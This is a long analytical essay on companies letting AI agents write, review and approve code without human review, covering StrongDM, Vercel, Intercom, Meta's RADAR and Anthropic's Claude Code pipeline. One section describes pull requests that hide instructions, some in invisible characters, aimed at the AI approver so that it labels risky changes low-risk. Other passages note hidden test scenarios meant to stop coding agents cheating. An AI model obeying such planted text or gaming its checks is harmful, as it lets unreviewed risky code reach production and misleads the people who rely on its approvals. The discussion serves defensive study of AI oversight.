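StrongDM's software has to work with other companies' services, including Okta for employee logins and Slack for messaging. Testing against the real services is slow because they limit how many requests a customer can make. So the agents built working imitations of Okta, Slack, Jira and three Google products, which the team calls the Digital Twin Universe. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these imitations and test failures that would be dangerous on a live service.

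Willison, who visited the team in October 2025, watched simulated employees introduce themselves in the imitation Slack before requesting access to other systems. As Willison (2026) understood it in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, the team gave its agents each service's public documentation and had them build a copy from it. Jay Taylor, one of the engineers, later added that they aimed for full compatibility with the popular software libraries programmers use to connect to the real service. That gave the agents an outside standard, much as Node's tests did for Bun.

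The imitations greatly speed up feedback, but they may be wrong in ways the documentation doesn't reveal. Suppose the real login service takes a minute to cut off a dismissed employee, but the imitation does it immediately. Code that relies on the immediate cut-off would pass every scenario, but in practice the employee would keep access for a minute.

StrongDM's way of scoring results raises a different problem for security software. Because much of the company's software contains AI and doesn't behave the same way every time, the team measures "satisfaction", the share of all runs through the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user, rather than pass or fail. An AI model helps judge this. A score of 99.9% would be excellent for a program that summarises meetings, but risky for one that decides who may open a database, because an attacker will look for the one run in a thousand that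 goes wrong and then repeat it.

### Who answers for security software

Willison wrote that security software was the last thing one would expect a company to build from unreviewed AI code. It also fits the three conditions poorly. An employee whom the software wrongly locks out will complain within minutes, but one it wrongly lets in has no reason to, so the more dangerous mistake gets slower feedback. An administrator can withdraw the permission but can't retrieve data that someone has already copied. The blast radius may be every system the software guards.

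It isn't clear how much of what StrongDM sells came from the factory. StrongDM's *Factory* describes the output as production code. The products it lists include tools for running the agents and StrongDM ID, a platform for managing identities, so at least some of the unread code was for security.

Two days after McCarthy's announcement, Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* asked who would be liable if a subtle error in such code caused an access system to fail. It could be the engineers who designed the factory, the company whose model wrote the code, or the company that sold the product. The article adds that if a customer asked how the software was made, StrongDM could truthfully answer that agents wrote it and that its satisfaction score was high enough, but the customer would have no standard for judging whether that was acceptable. AI-built products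 come with much the same disclaimers that software companies have used for decades.

But those disclaimers already protected companies whose engineers did read the code, so dropping review didn't create the liability problem. Customers do lose evidence, because after a failure a conventional company can usually identify who approved the change and ask what they checked. The article suggests that a confident company could offer a warranty based on its scenarios or on the accuracy of its imitations. No company had done so, partly because insurers had no way to price the risk.

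The Stanford article's other objection is that the agent writing the code and the model judging it may have the same blind spots. Hiding the scenarios stops the agent from cheating but doesn't solve this problem. If both misinterpret what "read-only access" allows, the code will be wrong and still get a good score. The people who choose the scenarios can reduce this risk if they don't make the same mistake.

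### The argument over dark factories

In early 2026, Dan Shapiro published a five-level scale of AI-assisted programming and called the top level the "dark factory". The name comes from factories that run with the lights off because only robots work there. The Japanese company FANUC has had one since 2001, according to Osmani's *Software Factories, Light and Dark* (2026). In the software version, no person reads the code before it ships.

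Osmani argues that with AI, almost every step of software development takes little effort except judging the code at review. Speeding up the other steps only makes the review queue longer, and removing the reviewer leaves a company with code that nobody understands. His main evidence is the experience of Dex Horthy, co-founder of HumanLayer, who ran a dark factory for about four months. The tests kept passing, but the project failed badly enough that people had to read through the code themselves to find out why.

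This is one project, and Osmani gives few details. OpenAI's team had already worked for longer without the same result, perhaps because of its strict structure and constant cleaning. Horthy's rule of thumb that agents start losing track of the task after about twenty steps is also hard to reconcile with six-hour Codex runs. Still, a product can work well in its first year and be very hard to change in its third, and neither factory is old enough to rule that out.

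Osmani would have people discuss a 200-line plan before an agent starts, so that they don't have to work out the plan afterwards from 2,000 lines of code. He would let a task's code go unread only if the check on it is easy to run, frequent and hard to fake. One example is a nightly job of Horthy's that fixes a single kind of untidy code and opens one small pull request. Osmani thinks people should still read the code for login systems, billing and the interfaces that customers' programs rely on. By that standard, StrongDM picked one of the worst possible products for its experiment. A company can also have software sort changes by risk, as Vercel and Intercom do.

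Willison is more sympathetic to StrongDM. He likens the hidden scenarios to hiring an outside team to attack the product, which is expensive but works well. He asks how anyone can prove that software works when agents have written both the code and the tests, and calls this unsolved question perhaps the most consequential in software development. The price also puts him off. At $1,000 a day, each engineer adds about $20,000 a month to the budget, which would cover much of another engineer's pay to read code. The factory is worth the money only if it produces far more code than that second engineer could read.

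### What the companies have done since

OpenAI's team has moved further from human review. Between late December 2025 and early January 2026, after a new model came out, its output rose from 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day to between five and ten. By June it was 70 a week, according to Tessl. Tessl gives the starting figure as 3.5 a week, which is probably a mistake for 3.5 a day.

StrongDM's practice is harder to track because the security company Delinea bought it in March 2026. *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization* (Ordman, 2026) doesn't mention the factory, and I know of no later statement on whether its two rules still apply. Two weeks after the purchase, Delinea and Yubico (2026), a maker of hardware security keys, announced a product aimed at "AI Software Factories" that proves a verified person authorised what an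 agent did. The product gives a customer someone to hold responsible, although a person can authorise a change without reading it. *Delinea joins Anthropic project to test identity security* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that in September Delinea started using Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 to examine its own security code, including the parts that store and replace passwords and other credentials.

Across the rest of OpenAI, AI review has become stricter. In a December 2025 post about its code reviewer, OpenAI wrote that AI automatically reviewed every internal pull request and that the company could not assume code-generating systems were trustworthy. By September 2026, an AI security review could block any engineer's pull request without human involvement, according to Four Signals' *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers’ code* (2026). Thibault Sottiaux, an engineering lead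 at OpenAI, argues that this lets people focus earlier in the process, on what a change is for and how it should work.

Some evidence suggests that such reviewers find important faults. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that an AI security tool, in early use inside the company, found a critical flaw in the authentication that keeps different customers apart. It is much harder to establish how many faults the reviewers miss. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about the code reviewer, an OpenAI researcher says that even very experienced engineers struggled to tell whether its comments on other people's code were correct. OpenAI also trained that reviewer as part of the same Codex models that write code, so the concern about shared blind spots raised in the Stanford article applies here too.

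Letting an AI reviewer block changes is much safer than letting it approve them. If it blocks a good change, an engineer loses some time, and if it misses a bad one, the company is no worse off than it would be without the reviewer, as long as people haven't stopped checking because they trust it. When an AI's approval is enough to merge a change, as it can be in Lopopolo's repository, any fault the AI misses goes straight into the main version.

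## How Vercel and Intercom let software approve low-risk changes

The teams at OpenAI and StrongDM gave up human review for whole products, and both started from scratch. Most companies have an older product with paying customers, where only a few changes could do serious damage. Vercel, which hosts websites, and Intercom, which sells customer-service software, now let an AI approve changes that look harmless and leave the rest to people.

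*Risk-tiered merging* is a convenient name for this practice. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) argues for it on the grounds that agents can produce no more code than people can read if a person has to read every line. Risk-tiered merging drops human review for changes where a mistake is unlikely and would do little harm, so it works only if the company can identify those changes before they merge.

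### How Vercel sorts its pull requests

Vercel tried letting software approve low-risk changes in one of its largest repositories, which contains its marketing site, documentation, sign-up flow and customer dashboards, and receives over 400 pull requests a week. Each used to need a person's approval. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) reports that the average pull request took 29 hours to merge once it was ready for review.

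Now a classifier built on Google's Gemini model reads the changed code, the title and the description, and labels each pull request HIGH or LOW risk. HIGH covers authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure, while LOW covers styling, tests, documentation, reorganised code and features still switched off. The classifier has to quote lines from the change, then explain its reasoning, then give the label. A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so this order makes it look for evidence before choosing a label. Each assessment costs about five cents.

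The classifier grades risk and doesn't look for bugs. Vercel tuned it to lean towards HIGH, because a mistaken HIGH causes one unnecessary review, while a mistaken LOW lets risky code through unread. But if it finds no evidence of risk in the changed code, it rates the change LOW, which is the wrong default when the risk is elsewhere. Suppose a designer at the online shop changes a function so that prices appear without decimals. The change looks like styling, but if the invoicing code reads its amounts from the same function, customers' invoices will be wrong.

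Two fixed rules apply regardless of the model's output. A pull request that changes 100 or more files is always HIGH risk, and changes to certain protected parts of the code always need approval from a designated person.

Vercel introduced the system in three phases. First, the classifier labelled every pull request without affecting merging, while the team spent about three weeks adjusting its instructions until the labels matched their own judgement. Then it posted its label and reasons on each pull request, with a link for engineers to report mistakes. In the third phase, Vercel's agent approved LOW changes, while HIGH changes got a warning and still needed human review. Engineers could request a human review of any change.

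Before starting, the team agreed to stop if the revert rate rose above 5.1%, if rollbacks rose above 7.2 a week, or if engineers turned against the system. Setting thresholds in advance is good practice because bad results are easy to explain away once they arrive. But these thresholds were loose. The revert limit was three times the normal rate of 1.7%. If it applied to all pull requests together, engineers would have had to revert more than 6% of the unreviewed ones before the experiment stopped, about 15 times the usual rate for low-risk changes. Phamous and colleagues also mention a safety threshold of 1%, which is a much better test.

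### What happened when review became optional

By April 2026, 58% of the repository's pull requests were merging without human review, and the average time to merge had dropped from 29 hours to 10.9. During the experiment, engineers reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and two of the 513 that were reviewed anyway. Rollbacks fell from 2.8 a week to 1.9. Only one of the rolled-back changes had caused an incident. It was a new rule for redirecting visitors, which the classifier had labelled HIGH risk and a person had reviewed and approved.

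The headline figure of 58% is hard to reconcile with the others. People voluntarily reviewed 43% of the low-risk pull requests, so at most 57% of those skipped review, and the share of all pull requests that skipped it must have been lower. The 58% may come from a later week, when fewer engineers were asking for reviews.

Review seems to have improved for the changes that people still read. The average reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five, and large high-risk changes waited 9 hours for a first review instead of 24.7. Reviewers raised security concerns on 27.2% of high-risk pull requests, up from 6.3%, though some of that rise may be because the warning points out what to worry about. Reviewers still rubber-stamped about one high-risk change in eight, almost the same share as before.

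The busiest period for merges also moved from mid-afternoon to between 6 and 10 in the evening, and the share of merges at weekends rose by 6.3 percentage points. Phamous and colleagues count this as a benefit, since nobody has to wait for a reviewer to come online. But it could also slow the feedback that makes it tolerable to merge changes that no person has read, because fewer colleagues are around in the evenings and at weekends to notice a fault and roll it back.

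### What zero reverts out of 671 can show

The true revert rate could be above zero even though none of the 671 changes was reverted. Phamous and colleagues put its upper limit at 0.6%, using a standard method, the Wilson interval. When there are no reverts, the upper limit is z² / (n + z²), where n is the number of changes and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. That gives 3.84 / 674.84, or 0.57%. If engineers reverted 0.57% of such changes in the long run, a batch of 671 would contain no reverts only about 2% of the time, so a much higher revert rate is unlikely.

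This is good evidence that reverts of unreviewed changes are rare. It's harder to tell whether skipping review made them more common, because there were only two reverts in the whole comparison. If those two had been distributed at random among the 1,184 low-risk changes, both would have been in the reviewed group about 19% of the time. A 95% interval for the effect of skipping review runs from about 14 fewer reverts per thousand changes to two or three more.

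Suppose Vercel wanted to be able to detect a doubling, from 0.4% to 0.8%. With the usual settings (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real effect), the number of changes needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.004 × 0.996 + 0.008 × 0.992) / (0.008 − 0.004)²

which comes to roughly 5,800. Vercel had 671 and 513. At its current pace, it would need about half a year to collect the unreviewed group alone. The 671 changes do make a rate as high as 0.8% unlikely. But the true rate with review might be 0.2% and not 0.4%, in which case review could be preventing half of all reverts and the experiment might well have missed it.

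This uncertainty may not matter much for low-risk changes. At the pessimistic end of the interval, skipping review adds one revert for every 400 changes. If a review takes ten minutes, 400 reviews take 67 hours, so reviewing every change would be worthwhile only if the average fault did more harm than losing 67 hours of an engineer's time. Few mistakes in styling or documentation do that much harm.

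That calculation is valid only if the two groups were alike, and they probably weren't. Engineers chose which changes to have reviewed, and an engineer who feels unsure about a change is more likely to ask for a review, so the unreviewed changes may have been safer from the start. Vercel could easily have settled this by having software pick at random which low-risk changes needed a review.

Reverts are also a narrow measure of harm. The shop's one-cent overcharge would never have led to a revert, because nobody noticed it. Someone who notices a fault may fix it with a new change instead of reverting the old one, and agents make such fixes easier. Faults that take months to appear would have come too late to be counted.

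The classifier labels 92% of security changes and 93% of data-integrity changes HIGH, and misses the rest. At that rate, one or two of every 20 security changes would be eligible to merge without anyone reading them, unless a fixed rule caught them. A single one could do more harm than hundreds of bad styling changes, and a count of zero among 671 mostly harmless changes is weak evidence of how often that will happen.

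The figures better support a more modest claim, that the classifier sorts changes well overall. Engineers reverted about 0.17% of all low-risk changes, reviewed or not, compared with a normal rate of 1.7% across the repository.

### Was mandatory review already empty?

Phamous and colleagues call the old rule "theater". Reviewers had approved over half of the pull requests without comment, and 18% in under five minutes. Salesforce's *Scaling Code Reviews* also describes reviewers approving changes superficially once a proper review takes more effort than it seems to be worth.

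A review can be useful even if it produces no comments. A reviewer can read a correct four-line fix in under five minutes and have nothing to add. Comments also don't capture benefits that Bacchelli and Bird's interviewees at Microsoft valued, such as learning how a colleague's code works. When review became optional at Vercel, people still reviewed 43% of the low-risk changes. Most of those reviews produced no comments either, but someone evidently thought they were worth doing.

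The claim has stronger evidence if it is limited to low-risk changes. Reviewers formally asked for corrections on only 0.9% of them. If that figure is typical, people had to read over a hundred low-risk pull requests under the old rule for each one they sent back.

Intercom makes the related argument that people had reviewed and approved every product change that ever caused it an outage. This proves very little, because if every change needs a person's approval, any change that causes an outage will have been approved by a person. The useful figure would be the number of outages reviewers prevented, which neither company has counted.

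### Intercom's specialised reviewers

Intercom gives its AI more to do than Vercel does. *AI is approving our pull requests* describes a reviewer made up of separate agents, each with one job. One agent judges whether the pull request's description explains the problem properly, another checks whether the code matches the description, and others look for faulty logic, safety problems or patterns that have caused trouble before. Intercom's engineers write the guidance the agents follow and mark the agents' comments as helpful or not.

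The agents also trace what a change affects elsewhere in the code. In a trial on old pull requests, the system flagged a one-line change to on-screen text. The engineers assumed the objection was a mistake until they saw that the new text contradicted a validation rule in another part of the program. A similar change to the shop's website might offer returns within 60 days while the code still rejected them after 30. Vercel's classifier, which sees only the change and its description, could easily label such a change LOW.

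The system does not approve large changes and prompts engineers to split them up. This supports the third condition, bounded decisions, and gives engineers a reason to keep their agents' work small, since a small change can merge without waiting for a colleague. Code reaches production an average of 12 minutes after merging, and the engineer who ships it must watch it go live and be ready to roll it back.

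AI now approves over 19% of the pull requests in Intercom's two main codebases with no human reviewer. An initial pilot of just over 100 pull requests produced no reverts, though by the Wilson formula that sample is too small to rule out a revert rate of 3% or more. In the first four weeks of wider use, the AI system reviewed and approved 497 pull requests written by Claude.

Intercom reports that in backend code, which runs on the company's servers, engineers reverted 0.53% of AI-written changes and 5.39% of human-written ones. In frontend code, which runs in the customer's browser, the rates were 0.22% and 2.00%. Intercom presents this as evidence that its AI approval is at least as strict as human approval.

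But this comparison groups changes by who wrote them, not by who approved them. Agents write over 93% of Intercom's pull requests and AI alone approves about 19%, so if the figures cover the same period, people approved roughly four out of five of the agents' changes. The low revert rate therefore mostly describes code that a person had approved. To test its approval system, Intercom would have to compare AI-written changes that AI approved with AI-written changes of similar risk that people approved.

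It doesn't show that agents write safer code either. Darragh Curran, Intercom's chief technology officer, says that in an "agent-driven" pull request, an engineer gives Claude Code the problem and it writes all of the code. Engineers who almost always work this way presumably have a reason when they don't. They may be dealing with an emergency or a part of the system that agents handle badly, and such changes would go wrong more often whoever wrote them. The 5.39% revert rate for people's changes is also three times what Vercel considered normal. If the overall split applies to backend changes, agents would write about 930 of every 1,000 and people 70. Engineers would revert about five of the agents' changes and four of the people's, so the tenfold gap could depend on a handful of unusual changes.

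Intercom also reports that downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35% while the number of releases doubled. Downtime measures actual harm, so it is more informative than reverts, but Intercom was changing much else about its engineering in the same months.

People outside engineering now ship changes too. Curran mentions that Intercom's director of tax has changed the billing system, but doesn't say who approved those changes. If the AI did, possibly nobody who can read code had looked at them. Even when a change goes unreviewed, its author can usually be assumed to understand the code.

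Both companies have a commercial interest in these results. Vercel sells the kind of AI tools it used in the experiment, and Intercom sells an AI agent called Fin that answers customers' questions. Neither has published the underlying data.

### Size and risk at Customer.io and Rewind

Customer.io, which sells software for sending messages to customers, lets AI approve an even larger share, over 60% of pull requests. Bates explains in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that the system first grades a change's complexity by counting lines, files and the component boundaries it crosses. It then raises the grade if the change touches a sensitive area, such as permissions or encryption. It considers tests and other safeguards only after that. Good tests can make the system more confident in a complex change, but they never make the change count as simple.

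Bates gives an example of a fault that the code's tests missed. A developer wanted to send an outside service inactive users' IDs, how active they had been, and when they were last active. But the record the code sent also contained each user's full profile, including name and email address, and the service stored everything it received. The AI followed the data from one file to the next, noticed the leak and passed the change to a person.

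Customer.io reports no production incidents from more than 500 AI-approved changes in three months. Incidents are much rarer than reverts, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. If one such change in a thousand caused an incident, 500 changes would still produce none about 60% of the time. Merge time fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes, but the 3.5 hours covers all pull requests before the system existed, while the 33 minutes covers only the easy ones that the AI approved. Changes that went to a person took about a day to merge.

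Rewind, which backs up other companies' data, objects to judging a change's risk by its size. North (2026), in *Review is the bottleneck now*, notes that a 12-line database change can lock a table of 50 million rows and take down the product, while 3,000 lines of automatically regenerated code may carry almost no risk. This is a fair criticism of systems that check only size. But a limit like Intercom's is still useful because a small change is easier to undo, even when it turns out to be dangerous. A company can combine a size limit with other checks for risk, as Bates does.

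Rewind also limits how much the AI decides. More than a dozen specialised AI reviewers report problems, and an ordinary program applies written rules to decide whether the change needs a person to review it. Changes to login systems, secrets or the rules about who may approve things always need that review. People checked each repository's list of protected files. If an auditor asks why a change went through, an engineer can point to the rule, which isn't possible when a language model decides directly.

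In its first two weeks, the system judged about 40% of pull requests fit to approve, many of them routine version updates to Rewind's own libraries. When people also reviewed a change the AI had approved, they agreed with it about 99% of the time. That rate is impressive only if the reviewers were careful. North suspects that busy reviewers approve nearly everything, and if these reviewers did, an AI could score almost as well by approving every change.

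### The same idea at Meta's scale

Meta has a large sample of automated reviews. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. One model predicts how likely a change is to cause a production incident. A second reads the code and approves the change only if every part belongs to a safe category, such as removing unused code, and the model's confidence is at least 8 out of 10.

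RADAR gives well-tested automation more freedom than it gives people. An agent doing a particular repetitive task can qualify for automatic merging if that task has gone 60 days without an incident and with few reverts. The safest half of its changes can then merge, up to a daily limit and after a delay in which a person can object. By default, only the safest 5% of changes written by people can merge this way. The difference makes sense if the same task keeps producing similar changes, because its record then helps predict how safe the next one will be, while an engineer's next change may be nothing like the last.

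Engineers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and the RADAR-reviewed changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. But RADAR selects changes it rates as safe, so they should do better whether or not a person reads them. A larger sample wouldn't correct for that. Like Vercel's results, these show that software can identify safe changes, but not how much a human reviewer would have added. Adams and colleagues acknowledge the selection problem and note that engineers sometimes fix faults without a revert or an official incident.

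Adams and colleagues do offer one piece of direct evidence. In a loosely worded footnote, they appear to say that experts examined each incident and concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This evidence would be much stronger if Adams and colleagues said how many incidents there were and how the experts decided.

### Changes that try to mislead the approver

An AI that approves code reads text written by the person or agent seeking approval. That text can include instructions aimed at the AI, perhaps in a code comment or in invisible characters. Phamous and colleagues cite research in which attackers got past 12 published defences against such instructions, with success rates between 71% and 100%. Vercel removes invisible characters and tests the classifier against known tricks, but it doesn't rely on these measures alone.

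The system's main protection is that its classifier can't run code, open files or contact other systems. It can only answer HIGH or LOW, and other software turns that answer into a warning or an approval. If the answer is missing or malformed, the change goes to a person. First-time contributors never get automatic approval, so an attacker needs a trusted account or a way to influence a trusted engineer's agent.

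An attacker would aim to have a high-risk change labelled LOW, so Phamous and colleagues are too optimistic when they conclude that the worst outcome of a successful attack is the automatic approval of one low-risk change. Fixed rules limit the damage because they require a person to review certain files regardless of the text in the pull request. This protection depends on which files are listed.

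### Whether auditors accept a machine's approval

Many business customers will buy software only from a company with a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor assesses how the company protects its systems and data. The criteria come from AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. The criterion on changes requires a company to authorise, document, test and approve them, but doesn't specify who or what must approve them. AICPA (2022) wrote in a letter to the US securities regulator that its criteria don't require any specific set of controls. According to the accounting firm AAFCPAs (2023), a company can satisfy a criterion without having a control for every "point of focus", the more detailed guidance that accompanies it.

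This supports Vercel's argument that SOC 2 requires a consistent, recorded process but not a human reader. Vercel's head of compliance, one of the three authors, helped design the system. She and her colleagues argue that the records have improved, because 52% of the old approvals were a click with no explanation, while every change now has a written risk assessment.

Auditors' rules can be stricter than the criteria. In its client guide *Independent Code Review (systematically enforced segregation of duties)*, the audit firm Sensiba expects at least two people to take part in every code change. A company can show this by requiring peer review, requiring approval of releases, or using a system that stops developers from releasing their own code. Sensiba accepts automatic alerts as a last resort for small companies that can't do any of these. Audit firms also describe AICPA's 2022 revision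 of the criteria differently. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* interprets it as barring people from approving or testing their own work, while EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) lists only two additions on managing changes, which concern software patches and resilience.

It's unclear how "their own work" applies when Claude writes a change and an AI system approves it. Rewind requires a person to press the merge button on anything an agent submits and holds that person responsible for it. This ensures that someone is accountable, but not that anyone has read the change. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has its own rule on human sign-off. North calls it unacceptable for an AI to write, review and ship a change with no human checkpoint. Intercom's 497 "fully autonomous" changes appear to have been made this way,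 unless the engineer who prompted Claude counts as the checkpoint.

Intercom consulted its auditor, Schellman, before expanding the system, but doesn't report what Schellman concluded. It keeps the same evidence for an AI approval as for a human one. Other companies seem unsure whether auditors will accept AI approval. In *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, a post on the forum of the compliance-software company Vanta, someone planning to drop human approval for certain changes asks whether anyone's auditor has accepted this, and how to stop Vanta's software from flagging every automated merge as a failure.

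Tighter controls apply to financial code. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 governs financial reporting by public companies in the US. *A Step-by-Step SoD Implementation Guide*, published by the IT auditors' association ISACA, explains that companies separate duties under the Act so that no employee can both commit a fraud and hide it. Meta keeps all code covered by the Act out of RADAR, however safe a change looks. If the online shop were a listed company, its price calculation might well fall under the same rule, because it determines the revenue in the accounts.

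SLSA, a standard for protecting software against tampering, has the clearest requirement for a second human. At the highest of the four levels in its Source track, two "trusted persons", defined as humans, must agree to every change to a protected branch. The change's author can be one of them. The rule is partly meant to stop a single dishonest insider from slipping in malicious code.

SLSA lets an organisation make a standing exception for a "trusted robot", and gives Dependabot as an example. The exception requires that no one person can alter the robot's identity or code. An AI approver could meet this requirement and still fail to stop an insider, who could try to mislead it with the text of the pull request without touching its code.

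## How Anthropic's Claude Code team reviews code that Claude writes

Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code. Anthropic's Claude Code team has a rule that an agent's approval never counts as a person's, though auditors may not have settled whether an AI can stand in for a second person.

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang 2026, with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt) reports that the team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one human involved, who can be the author, and with no rise in reverts or incidents. Meeting this goal would make it routine to merge code that no second person has reviewed. The three argue that whether a human has read the code is a poor guide to what could go wrong and which check would catch it.

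### The checks a change goes through

Checking starts before the pull request, when engineers give Claude a way to verify its work, such as a test, a build or a screenshot to compare with the design, and ask it to show the output. A second agent then reviews the change without seeing the first agent's conversation, much as in the Bun port. For the online shop's rounding fix, Claude might show the notebook test failing on the old code and passing on the new code. That is better evidence than Claude's claim that the fix works, but Claude can still choose an easy test, just as Codex chooses what to record in its videos.

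CI then runs the tests again on several platforms, and any failure blocks the merge. Osmani (2026), in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, says that agents on the team commonly fix failed checks, respond to reviewers' comments and resolve conflicts with other changes while the author of the change does something else. This saves the author many interruptions, but an author who doesn't look again may never see the final code.

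Several agents search the change for faults in parallel. Other agents vote on each finding, and the findings they uphold go to the author in order of severity. A separate group of checks covers security, and unresolved findings from either review block the merge. Voting spares engineers false alarms, but it can't catch a fault that all the searching agents missed.

Anthropic has run a version of this reviewer on nearly all its pull requests since at least March, when it began offering the reviewer to customers. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. The findings don't block a merge unless the customer sets that up, according to Anthropic's documentation.

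A classifier then decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change. It resembles Vercel's classifier but has an extra level for the riskiest changes. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) lists billing, the auto-updater and CI files among the paths where people stay involved. The auto-updater matters because Claude Code runs on customers' own computers, and a broken updater could keep the fix from reaching them. A bad change to the CI files could disable the checks on every later change.

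A human may approve a change without reading it closely. In a conversation with Osmani that O'Reilly published, Cat Wu of the Claude Code team described skimming a change for design problems, assuming that earlier checks had dealt with correctness. If those checks miss a subtle billing error, the required human reviewer may well miss it too.

Approved changes enter a merge queue, which repeats the checks on the latest version of the code. This catches changes that work separately but not together, such as when one pull request renames the shop's discount function and another still uses the old name. New features usually start behind a flag, and Anthropic's employees try them first. The features then go to users who have chosen the latest version, and later to those on the stable version. The author and the on-call engineer watch for problems and can turn off the flag or revert the change.

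### Who counts as author and approver

The rule about agents' approvals is necessary because GitHub can count a bot's approval towards the number a repository requires. Anthropic's customer guide *ai in the pr review loop* tells customers to require approval from a code owner, a named person responsible for that part of the code. Otherwise one copy of Claude could approve a change that another copy wrote, and GitHub would record the requirement as met.

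A similar loophole exists on the author's side. If Claude counted as the only author of the code it writes, the engineer who prompted it could approve that code as though they were a second person. Treating the engineer as an author closes this loophole. The team's goal of one human "who can be the author" depends on the same idea, since the person who asked for the change is the only possible human author of most of the team's code.

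When Claude writes a pull request, it can be difficult to decide which people count as its authors. Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, reports that Claude Tag, which takes requests in Slack, lands 65% of the team's product-engineering pull requests. Three colleagues might shape one request in a Slack thread. If all three count as authors, an independent approval has to come from someone outside the thread.

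### What happened to reverts

From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests in Claude Code's codebase more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by over 40%. The total number of reverts could have risen or fallen, because both published figures give only the minimum change. For example, if merged pull requests rose from 1,000 to 2,000 and the revert rate fell from 2% to 1.2%, the number of reverts would have risen from 20 to 24.

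The lower rate is still a good result. The team had said in effect that it would count saved reading time as a gain only if reverts and incidents didn't rise, and the revert rate fell considerably. It's less clear how much of the improvement came from the review process. Anthropic released six new models between June and the start of September, and a better model may write code with fewer faults regardless of who reviews it. The AI reviewer was already in use in March, so its introduction can't explain a fall that began in June, though later improvements to it might.

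As at Vercel, the revert rate also excludes mistakes that people fix without a revert, including by turning off a flag. A team that gets better at such fixes will have fewer reverts even if it makes as many mistakes. The rate would also fall if the extra pull requests were mostly small and safe, which is plausible when an agent can fix a typo in response to a Slack message.

*Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that merges to the company's main repository rose from an average of about 2,500 a day in May to over 30,000 in September. Claude Code has its own repository, so its revert rate isn't evidence of how safe those merges were.

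The figure of 30,000 also seems to come from an exceptional day. Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, reports that the company's chart shows about 17,000 merges a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on 9 September. Anthropic replaced pull requests with its own kind of change request over the summer, and if people and agents now split their work into smaller pieces, some of the growth doesn't reflect more work. Even so, spending five minutes reviewing each of 17,000 changes would take about 177 people working eight hours every day. Willison guesses that the new Fable and Mythos models are a key cause of the growth.

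### Claude's blind spots

The reviewers that Wang, Osmani and Lunt describe are all copies of Claude, so paddo raises the same worry about shared blind spots that the Stanford article raised about StrongDM. How much it helps to use several agents depends heavily on whether they miss different things.

Suppose a single agent misses 40% of faults. If five agents miss faults independently, all five miss a given fault 0.4⁵ of the time, or about 1%. Suppose instead that 20% of faults are of a kind Claude never notices, and that each agent independently misses a quarter of the rest. A single agent still misses 40% overall, but five agents together miss 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25⁵, or just over 20%, and adding another fifty would hardly help.

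In paddo's own tests, models tended to repeat their mistakes. Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. So paddo has a model from another company review each change after Claude reviews it. In 51 such reviews, the second model found a serious bug 29 times. One bug counted a refund twice after a payment timed out, and another let one user read another user's files. About a quarter of the second model's findings were wrong, and Claude rejected those.

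These figures probably make Claude look worse than it is. The 44 serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and one large pull request accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews. Some code had changed between the two reviews, so Claude had never seen a few of the bugs. The results also weren't compared with a second review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs. I still find the basic advice convincing, because a second model costs little and the repeated failures are what a shared blind spot would produce. Bronsdon (2026) gives the same advice in *My Robot Army*, despite thinking that people should stop reading code except in truly critical systems.

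Anthropic would have to send unreleased code to a competitor to do this, or run an open model on its own machines. It has another way to look for blind spots. According to paddo, the team turns every past incident into a test case for the reviewer, and keeps a change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or model only if the score improves. This measures how many known faults the reviewer catches, which Vercel and Intercom haven't measured. But a fault has to cause an incident before it becomes a test case, so the score can't cover kinds of fault that nobody has noticed yet.

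### Fifty rounds overnight

One of the Claude Code team's pull requests went through more than fifty rounds of review in one night, with one agent raising problems and another trying to fix them. Two people would have stopped or talked to each other long before that. Each fix gave the reviewer new code to criticise, and it could also criticise the existing code, which was larger still. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that a reviewer was spending most of its effort on code that existed before the change.

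The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. When OpenAI's team had a similar problem with agents that couldn't agree, it told reviewers to lean towards merging. Anthropic's solution seems safer because it sends a troublesome change back to its author instead of making it easier to merge. Some of those changes will be sound, and the author will have to work out whether the problem is in the code or the review. The three-round limit also doesn't show which findings were worth raising. When paddo's large pull request went through round after round of review, many of the refund bugs were real, but the previous round's fixes may have introduced some of them.

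The endless review was an expensive failure but not an especially dangerous one, because it held code back. The InfoQ summary also mentions, but doesn't identify, a control that the team says it doesn't yet have.

### Does anyone need to understand the whole program?

Wang, Osmani and Lunt caused the most argument by saying that nobody keeps a complete mental model of how all the parts of Claude Code fit together, and that "we don't think anyone needs to". This quotation is reported in *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head* (claudenews, 2026), an anonymous commentary on the InfoQ article.

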